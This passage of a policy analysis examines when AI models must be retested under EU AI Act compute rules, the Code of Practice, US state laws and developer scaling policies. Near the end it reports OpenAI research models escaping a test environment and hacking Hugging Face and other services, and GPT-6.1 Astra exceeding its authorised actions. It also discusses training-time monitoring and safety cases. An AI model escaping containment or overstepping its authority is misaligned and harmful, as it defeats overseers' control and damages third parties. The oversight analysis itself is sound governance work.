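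The split also depends on the order of the calculation. Ord adds the training first, at a low token count, and then lengthens the reasoning. Lengthening the older model's reasoning first might barely raise its score, because it had never learned to use such long chains of thought. Most of the gain would then seem to come from the training. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning taught the model to use the extra tokens productively, so his percentages don't mean that the old model could have achieved most of the gain through longer reasoning alone.

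He also leaves open whether, from one generation of reasoning models to the next, ten times more reinforcement learning would improve answers at every token count or mainly let the model benefit from still longer reasoning. Outsiders can't easily find out, because each new public model includes other improvements too, and comparing models would mix their effects with those of reinforcement learning.

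### Frequent releases and unknown base models

Assessors have little time to work out what has changed. Epoch AI found that the lead among AI models changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that models held it for a median of about seven weeks. The 23-day wait for the deep research card would have taken up nearly half of that time. An assessment of the leading model can therefore soon be out of date as a guide to the best available capability. The count doesn't measure how quickly any one model improved after release, because a new leader can be an entirely new model.

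An update can also make a model worse at some tasks. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in March and June 2023. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other whole numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. Some of the lost skill may therefore have remained in the weights, and a different prompt could have brought it out. GPT-4 is now very old, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every update improves every capability.

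All this evidence is hard to interpret, mainly because outsiders rarely know whether a new version uses the same base model as the old one. If it does, any improvement came from post-training, more inference compute or better software. Otherwise, the comparison is between two different models, even if they share a product name.

Outsiders can measure how much better Gemini 3's upgraded Deep Think, released in February 2026, scores than its predecessor, but only Google knows how much of the improvement came from changes to the weights. The upgrade's name suggests an improved mode of the existing Gemini 3 model. However, *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) describes it as the technical foundation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google launched shortly afterwards with "updated core intelligence". In the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), Google calls that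 model the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series, which could mean either a new round of post-training or a new base model.

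## What the law counts, and when it requires a new assessment

Whether Gemini 3.1 Pro is a new model or another version of Gemini 3 has legal consequences. In the European Union, the answer depends on whether Google did another large pre-training run. In California it matters less, because a developer must publish the same kind of report for a new model and a "substantially modified" old one. Lawmakers in both places had to decide which computation counts towards a threshold and which later changes require a developer to assess or report again.

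### Two routes into the strictest category

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A model's provider is, roughly, the company that develops it and offers it in the EU under its own name. The Act puts the heaviest duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

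Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but its duties continue while the Commission decides.

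The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, whatever its training compute. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include training compute and the number of users. They also include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to, all of which can change after release.

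Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model below the compute threshold enters the systemic-risk category as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, meaning it is as capable as the leading models, even if the Commission hasn't designated it. But unless the Commission adopts other criteria, only the compute rules require a provider to notify it. If a model catches up with the leaders through better post-training or longer reasoning, its provider need not tell the Commission, which has to discover the capability some other way.

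The Commission also expects the standard for high-impact capabilities to rise as models improve. In two years, a small model could match today's most dangerous systems and still fall outside the category, because the leading models would be more capable by then.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so providers have good reason to follow them.

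### Which computation goes into the total

Recital 111 of the Act counts computation used to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", including computation for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. Under the guidelines, providers should count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Use of computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
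|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | yes |
| Writing synthetic training data that stays private, including discarded answers | yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | no |
| Training the teacher model used for distillation | no |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | no |
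| Safety tests | no |

Some inference compute therefore counts. If a developer has a model write 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100, unless the data are public. This rule covers the cycle of amplification and distillation that Ord describes. Computation that customers use after release still does not count.

Under the exception for distillation, a company repeating the s1 experiment with private data would count the computation used to write the worked solutions, but not the far larger amount Google used to train the Gemini model that wrote them. A small model can therefore learn a great deal from a strong teacher model while its counted computation stays low.

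The Commission expects a provider below the threshold to keep tracking its computation throughout the model's life, and to notify the Commission if later training takes the total over the threshold, even though the words "prior to deployment" might suggest that the count stops at release. Estimates can have an error margin of up to 30%.

### When a changed model becomes a new one

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. All later development by the provider, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle. A round of reinforcement learning therefore produces a new version of the same model, however much it improves performance. The Commission chose this broad definition because the stages of development overlap and repeat, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

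A spring 2025 draft of the EU guidelines would have treated an update by a model's original developer as a new model if it used more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The final version applies this test only to other companies, according to Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025).

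Under the final rule, an updated model is still the same model, so its provider must still assess it continuously, and every round of training adds to one running total. But the provider also avoids any rule that applies only to new models. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) sees an argument that a model released before 2 August 2025 keeps its grace period, which runs until 2 August 2027, even if the provider updates it. On that reading, only another large pre-training run would end the grace period early, and a company could spend two years improving an old base model before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied to it.

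A company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider itself only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model had systemic risk, a modifier that exceeds that share must notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original training compute uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

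The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model's risks in ways that the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee. It made the threshold proportional because training on the same data takes more computation for a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The experiments suggest that many important modifications, such as the s1 fine-tuning, will never come near the one-third compute threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports similar cases in which institutions fine-tuned open models and quickly changed their capabilities using far less than a third of the compute. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still treat a smaller modification as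 significant. The guidelines don't specify whether several small modifications should be added together.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and then improves it with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning:

total training compute = 6 × 10^24 + 1.5 × 10^24 = 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP

reinforcement learning as a share of the original = 1.5 / 6 = 25%

The total is below 10^25 FLOP and would still be below it if the true figure were 30% higher. The share is below one-third, so another company that did the same reinforcement learning wouldn't become a provider under the indicative test. The one-third test doesn't apply when the original developer does the training.

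If customers used ten times as much inference compute on each task, then at the low end of Ord's range the model would perform like one trained with about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the threshold. The compute counted under the law would still be 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

A second round of training of the same size would bring the total to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third would take it past 10^25. The developer would then have to notify the Commission.

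The result could be different if another company carried out the third round. The total would still be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but that company would have added only 17% to the compute already used, too little to make it a provider under the indicative test. The original developer would not have made the change. The model could therefore cross the threshold without anyone clearly having a duty to report it.

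DeepSeek-R1, whose training total was also well below 10^25 FLOP, shows that such figures are realistic.

### When signatories must assess again

Under the Act, providers of models with systemic risk are expected to assess and reduce the risks continuously, but it sets no timetable for testing. A voluntary code written by independent experts gives more detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and DeepSeek are not listed as signatories. Providers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

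*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out two levels of testing in its safety chapter. Under Measure 1.2, signatories run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points they choose and justify. They can define the trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances, such as the tools and computing power available to the model. Worrying results can lead to the second level, a deeper assessment.

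In a full assessment, the signatory identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable and adds protections if they are not. It must do this before releasing the model and again whenever the model meets certain conditions in Measure 7.6. It can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. It also sends an updated Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules.

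| Event | What the signatory must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches a trigger point that the signatory has set | Lighter evaluation | At that point |
| There are reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds | Full assessment and updated report | Within a reasonable time |
| The signatory's own change to the model creates such grounds | Full assessment and updated report | Before the change reaches the market |
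| The model is among the signatory's most capable on the market | Full assessment and updated report | At least every six months, with exceptions |

One example the Code gives of reasonable grounds is a material change in the model's capabilities through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute, so it covers all three routes to a higher score to some extent. Another is a material improvement in evaluation methods. This can require a new assessment of a model whose weights haven't changed, for example if testers develop a scaffold that brings out much more of its capability.

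The six-month duty doesn't apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances are unchanged since the last report. A signatory can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. Models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed are also exempt.

The Code's main weakness here is that the signatory decides whether a change is material. If GPT-5.4 Pro was GPT-5.4 Thinking with more inference compute and a better scaffold, as its critics came to believe, OpenAI had made the kind of change the Code describes. But OpenAI would have needed a new full assessment before release only if the change materially undermined its earlier case for accepting the risks. OpenAI's original report might also have covered the Pro configuration.

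Outsiders can't easily check this because signatories send their reports to the AI Office. They must publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The lack of a public system card for GPT-5.4 Pro therefore doesn't show that OpenAI broke the Code.

### How thorough the tests must be

Appendix 3 of the Code sets a standard for elicitation, because repeating a weak test is little use. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning the model and adjusting its inference compute, scaffolds and tools. Their testing must at least match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and the conditions in which signatories expect customers to use it.

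This could require testing with large token budgets. In AISI's cyber tests, the best models completed much longer tasks with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, at a price most attackers could afford. A signatory that tested only with the smaller budget would struggle to show that its tests matched what a serious attacker could do.

The Code requires an adequate compute budget but doesn't set a minimum number of tokens, so a signatory and the AI Office could still disagree about what is enough. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. That is four weeks, more than half the median time that a leading model keeps its lead, according to Epoch AI's count. A developer that releases updates often would need to run assessments alongside development or rely heavily on earlier results.

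Signatories must also leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment and for the possibility that testers failed to elicit the model's full capability. Heim and Koessler's safety buffer serves a similar purpose by lowering the compute threshold, whereas the Code's margin applies to a particular model and risk.

Some models can avoid part of this work. A model may count as similarly safe or safer with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions when compared with a reference model:

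1. The signatory doesn't foresee any materially different way for the risk to cause harm.
2. The model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. There are no other known differences, for example in tools or protections, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication or have completed the full process with acceptable results. If a new model qualifies for a given risk, the signatory doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the six-month updates also stop.

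This is reasonable for a small, weaker version of a product that has already passed a full assessment. But running a lightweight benchmark with a small token budget could make two models look equal when one would improve much more with extra compute. The third condition should exclude such a model if the signatory knows about the difference. Signatories must also allow for measurement error, though they would need some results at larger budgets to know how much error to allow for.

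### Whether EU law covers inference compute

Researchers disagree about whether EU law covers inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies the Act's systemic-risk presumption as "silent" on inference, along with a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging rules. It states that none of these regimes imposes an obligation tied to inference.

Ansari is right about the threshold, as the worked example shows. But his broader statement is inconsistent with the Code, under which an increase in inference compute can be a reason for a full assessment. Under the Code, signatories should also consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the computing resources available when the model runs.

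The two views are compatible if selection and reassessment are considered separately. The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and in practice training compute is the main criterion for selecting them. A provider that increases a model's inference compute tenfold may have to reassess it if the model is above the training-compute threshold. For a model trained on 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, the provider has no such duty under the Code unless the model has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it.

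### Enforcement in the EU

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. It can now demand information, run its own evaluations and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For companies that signed the Code, the Commission focuses on whether they follow it. Other providers can expect more requests for information, including about changes they have made over a model's life. The power to run evaluations is particularly useful because the AI Office can test an updated model without relying on the provider's view of whether the change was material. The Office still needs enough staff and computing power, and a basis for deciding which updates to test.

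### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the total includes initial training and any later fine-tuning or modifications. A developer that pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later used 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold. As in the EU, longer reasoning after release would not count toward the total.

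A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model (one above the threshold) or a substantially modified version of one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company (summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2025). Their transparency reports must include summaries of these assessments.

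California requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified" by an amount of computation or a rise in test scores, so it relies heavily on the developer's own triggers. A company could reasonably decide that a major round of reinforcement learning qualifies but a longer reasoning setting does not. The developer also has to review its framework at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), but this review is not an annual test of every model.

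New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure and also requires a report on new or substantially modified frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to issue rules to implement the Act, and could use them to clarify what counts as a substantial modification.

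Companies that only host models or build applications on them are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. A company that builds a powerful scaffold around someone else's model would therefore have no duty under this law to assess the combination. The exclusion protects thousands of ordinary software firms, but it leaves scaffolding, one of the three routes to higher capability, largely uncovered.

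Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. California left annual third-party audits out of SB 53, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final law omits third-party audits too. An annual audit is due whether or not the developer considers its latest update substantial. But an auditor may check only whether the developer followed its procedures, without testing the model again. A developer can also release several updates between audits.

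### Changes planned in advance

The EU AI Act defines "substantial modification" more precisely, but only for high-risk AI systems. These are systems used in sensitive areas, such as screening job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A later change counts as one if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, the provider can avoid a new assessment by describing the changes and their effect on performance in advance. For example, a provider might plan to retrain a recruitment tool every three months and set limits on how its accuracy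 may change. Retraining within those limits would not require a new assessment. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is little experience of how well this works.

General-purpose models have no equivalent exemption. Signatories to the Code must describe how they plan to develop a model over the next six months and when their case for accepting its risks would no longer hold. But they must still complete a new assessment before releasing any planned change that would materially undermine that case.

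This stricter treatment makes sense given the evidence about post-training. A company can specify acceptable limits for a recruitment tool because it has one main task. It is much harder to predict every way a round of reinforcement learning might change a model that can write software, advise on laboratory work and run for hours without supervision. Advance approval could still suit small, routine updates if the developer tested them against agreed limits.

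### Thresholds as a first filter

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small models can outperform much larger ones. These thresholds also do not account for techniques that improve a model when it runs. She called the current approach shortsighted and recommended combining compute with other measures of risk and using thresholds that adjust over time.

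Defenders such as Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold is only a first filter. Ansari similarly says that thresholds are useful for screening models but can't govern what happens after training.

This reply deals well with harmless models that exceed the threshold. An EU provider can present evidence that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category, and must notify the Commission again if the facts behind a successful argument change substantially. The reply is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because later testing can't correct the error if the model never reaches it.

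The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate models based on their capability. SB 53 has no comparable provision for a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however well it performs with a better scaffold or a larger inference budget. The revenue test doesn't help, because it adds duties only for companies that have already trained a frontier model. Covering models below the threshold would require a test based on capability or on the company itself.

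## Developers' own rules for testing again, and their record

A developer's own rules can cover any of its models, whatever their training compute. This is partly why OpenAI has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that EU and Californian law regulate, while its older Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, does not depend on legal compute thresholds. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have policies similar to the Preparedness Framework. The first versions of all three used a multiple of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) as a signal to test again. The companies now rely more on their own judgement.

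### The first numbers

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also committed to testing them every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) three months later. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's promise to evaluate all frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company would fine-tune each model for dangerous capabilities, then test it with and without protections. Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

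| Policy | When the developer planned to test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | every 4 times effective compute, and every 3 months | replaced October 2024 |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | every 2 times effective compute during training | replaced April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | every 6 times effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | replaced February 2025 |
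| Anthropic, October 2024 | every 4 times effective compute, or after 6 months of accumulated post-training improvements | replaced February 2026 |

Anthropic also planned a safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. If a model fell just short of the warning level in one test, the next test would come at four times that compute, leaving room for a further 1.5-fold increase while the testers worked.

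The 2023 policy also made some allowance for later improvements. It put a model in the dangerous category if post-training costing less than 1% of the total training cost could make it dangerous. The s1 fine-tuning, at about 0.01% of the original compute, would fall within that limit, while DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, at probably a few percent, would exceed it. If Anthropic later found that it had underestimated a released model that could pass the tests for dangerous capabilities, the company would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

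### An effective-compute trigger, worked through

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, defines an effective-compute increase of K as an improvement equal to that from training the baseline model with K times as much compute. To measure it, a developer can train several models of different sizes with the old method and plot their loss against training compute. The developer then measures the new model's loss and reads off the plot how much compute the old method would have needed to match it.

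Suppose that, with the old method, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.10. The new model's loss is 0.07 lower than that of the last model the developer fully tested:

increase in effective compute = 10^(0.07 / 0.10) ≈ 5

A fivefold increase in effective compute could come from twice as much actual compute and a 2.5-fold gain from better methods. That increase would have triggered two tests under OpenAI's first policy, at 2 times and 4 times, and one under Anthropic's, but it would not have reached Google DeepMind's trigger. A regulator counting FLOP would see only the doubling in actual compute.

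Under version 2.2, Anthropic compared each model with the last one given a comprehensive assessment, so small improvements added up. Two updates of 1.7 times each would bring the total to 2.9 times, and a third would bring it to 4.9 times and trigger a new assessment.

### Why reinforcement learning and scaffolds escape the measure

Loss measures only how well a model predicts text, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without improving those predictions. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, and said that how to measure it was an open research question.

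A developer could estimate effective compute from test scores instead of loss, but the result would depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored twice as high as DeepSeek-V3 on the AIME mathematics exam, only about five points higher on obscure facts, and slightly lower on following format instructions. The same training could therefore look like a huge increase in effective compute, a modest one or a small decrease. Davidson and colleagues had the same difficulty with compute-equivalent gain.

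Adding a scaffold doesn't change a model's weights, so a measure taken on the weights alone stays the same. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by more than 35 points when ARC Prize changed the harness, but this measure would have shown no increase.

From October 2024, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment once six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. It said it used calendar time because it did not yet have a metric to estimate the effect of these improvements more precisely. The rule applied to existing models as well as new ones, so a model with unchanged weights could need a new assessment because people had learned to get more out of it.

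However, the amount of progress made in six months can vary widely. In 2025, Epoch AI cited a rate of growth in post-training compute of tenfold every four months. At that rate, compute would grow 5.6-fold in three months and 32-fold in six. That pace could not last, but the choice of interval can matter a lot when methods are changing quickly.

### Anthropic's first year under its own rule

Anthropic's public record of changes to its policy (2026) includes a review of the first year. In that review, the company said it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

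The delay was trivial, but the missing elicitation could have mattered a great deal. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, repeated attempts more than tripled the share of software faults that one model could repair. An assessment done on time without such methods can be more misleading than one that includes them but is a few days late.

Anthropic said the three-month deadline had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing, and it extended the interval to six months. It also dropped the fixed buffer and a rule that set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. Instead, testers had to match the efforts of realistic attackers and estimate informally how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next assessment. They also had to test versions without safety training, since a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out.

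By early 2026, the conclusions had become harder to reach too. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, a capability that would have called for stronger protections. But it acknowledged that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

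### Risk Reports

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which introduced Risk Reports. In these, the company describes its models' capabilities and protections and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months and no longer includes the fourfold trigger.

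Each report covers every model that is publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers some internal models, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The company must include evaluation results for each model, but the policy does not explicitly require it to repeat the tests for each report.

Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis in two situations:

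- It releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from serious misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

A smaller update can wait for the next regular report. Suppose Anthropic released such an update just after a report's coverage date, published that report 30 days later, and published the next one six months after that. The update could then go about seven months without appearing in a Risk Report, though Anthropic might still describe it in a system card.

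Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do after a bad result. Under its 2023 policy, it promised to pause training if a model approached a danger level for which it had no adequate protections. Under the 2026 policy, its specific commitments to delay development depend largely on competitors. For example, they apply if Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, or if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures. Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone may let less careful developers set the pace. It says it may still pause in other circumstances.

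About once a year, an outside party must check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This check does not cover whether the risk assessments were right. A full external review of a Risk Report is required only if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one, or if the report both covers a model capable of automating AI research and omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

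### OpenAI's move towards checks during training

OpenAI replaced its first policy in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and company leaders accept or reject them, with oversight from a board committee. The policy focuses on new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. The company therefore has to judge how capable an update might be before deciding how thoroughly to test it.

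This approach depends on testing models before they can do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was a highly capable research model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had never released this model, so an assessment timed for release would have come too late.

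In August, OpenAI announced stronger monitoring, alignment and containment measures across all stages of training. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured and tested its research environments. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI meanwhile used smaller training runs and evaluations to gather evidence about how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many other research workloads remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

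OpenAI also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that this takes about 20% extra compute and that the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Continuous monitoring can catch dangerous behaviour between scheduled tests. But it only covers what a model does during the run, so it can't replace a test of what the model could do if someone tried to misuse it.

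In September 2026, OpenAI went further and proposed requiring a safety case before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system poses an acceptable risk. The developer might argue that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm.

This would add a check during the part of development that the effective-compute trigger measures worst. The developer would need to justify further training even if the model's loss had barely changed. The first of the three arguments would be the hardest to maintain, because the run is meant to make the model more capable. Evidence from the current checkpoint shows what the model can do now, so the developer would also need to forecast what the next stage of training might add and decide when to stop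 and check that forecast.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI therefore did not rely on its assessment of GPT-6 Astra for the next version, and it gave up a planned release because of what the new tests found. A rule requiring a test every six months would not have prompted one so soon. A rule based on effective compute might not have prompted one either, because the reported problem was the model exceeding its authority, which can get worse without the model becoming more capable.

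The case can't show how well OpenAI handles updates it decides not to test. The public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI tested it, found a problem and held it back. If the company had wrongly judged an update too minor to test, there would be no test result to report. To estimate how often OpenAI makes this mistake, an outsider would need a full list of updates and the chance to test a random sample of those it didn't test.

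### How outside reviewers rate the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, scored the policies of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria, with reasons for each score. The criteria were adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

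| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including continuous monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The score for treating risks is only a rough guide to how well a developer plans for post-training gains, because it covers security and other protections as well as continuous monitoring, the part most closely related to retesting. Stelling and colleagues scored whether the written policy contained a commitment, and did not check how well the developer carried it out. Their results also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident.

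In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, used the elicitation standard in the EU's Code of Practice as a benchmark for what eight companies had reported about the tests they ran. It described each company's reporting and gave no scores.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported using several elicitation techniques. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic adjusted token limits in cyber tests and allowed five attempts in some virology tests. OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at each capture-the-flag exercise, but did not specify which of its tests used custom post-training or scaffolds. Google DeepMind allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts in cyber tests. In its tests of machine-learning research, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. Both sets totalled about 32 hours.

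The Institute found no mention of elicitation methods for the models it examined from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. These companies may have used such methods without reporting them. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

### The dispute over fixed numbers

Developers have good reasons for avoiding fixed numbers. Anthropic's three-month deadline led to rushed tests, and its sixfold buffer required predictions that nobody could make with confidence. The company also found that detailed testing methods soon went out of date. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. It adds that the outcome will depend on how Anthropic implements the change and how other companies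 react.

Critics reply that outsiders can't hold a company to a promise this flexible. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. AI Lab Watch writes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's 2025 version is clearer than the first, but not much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, and that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

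Anthropic's record offers evidence both for and against fixed rules on when to test again. The three-day delay counted as a lapse only because the policy set a deadline. Under the 2026 policy, outsiders could not easily show that the company was late in deciding that a model was "significantly more capable". But the deadline did nothing to ensure good elicitation, and outsiders could never check whether the fourfold trigger had been met, because only Anthropic had the figures for effective compute.

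METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, sets fixed points for quick tests and leaves more room for judgement about full assessments. A developer using it would run lighter, possibly automated tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before giving a model new tools or opening it to new teams. It would follow the Code in timing full assessments.

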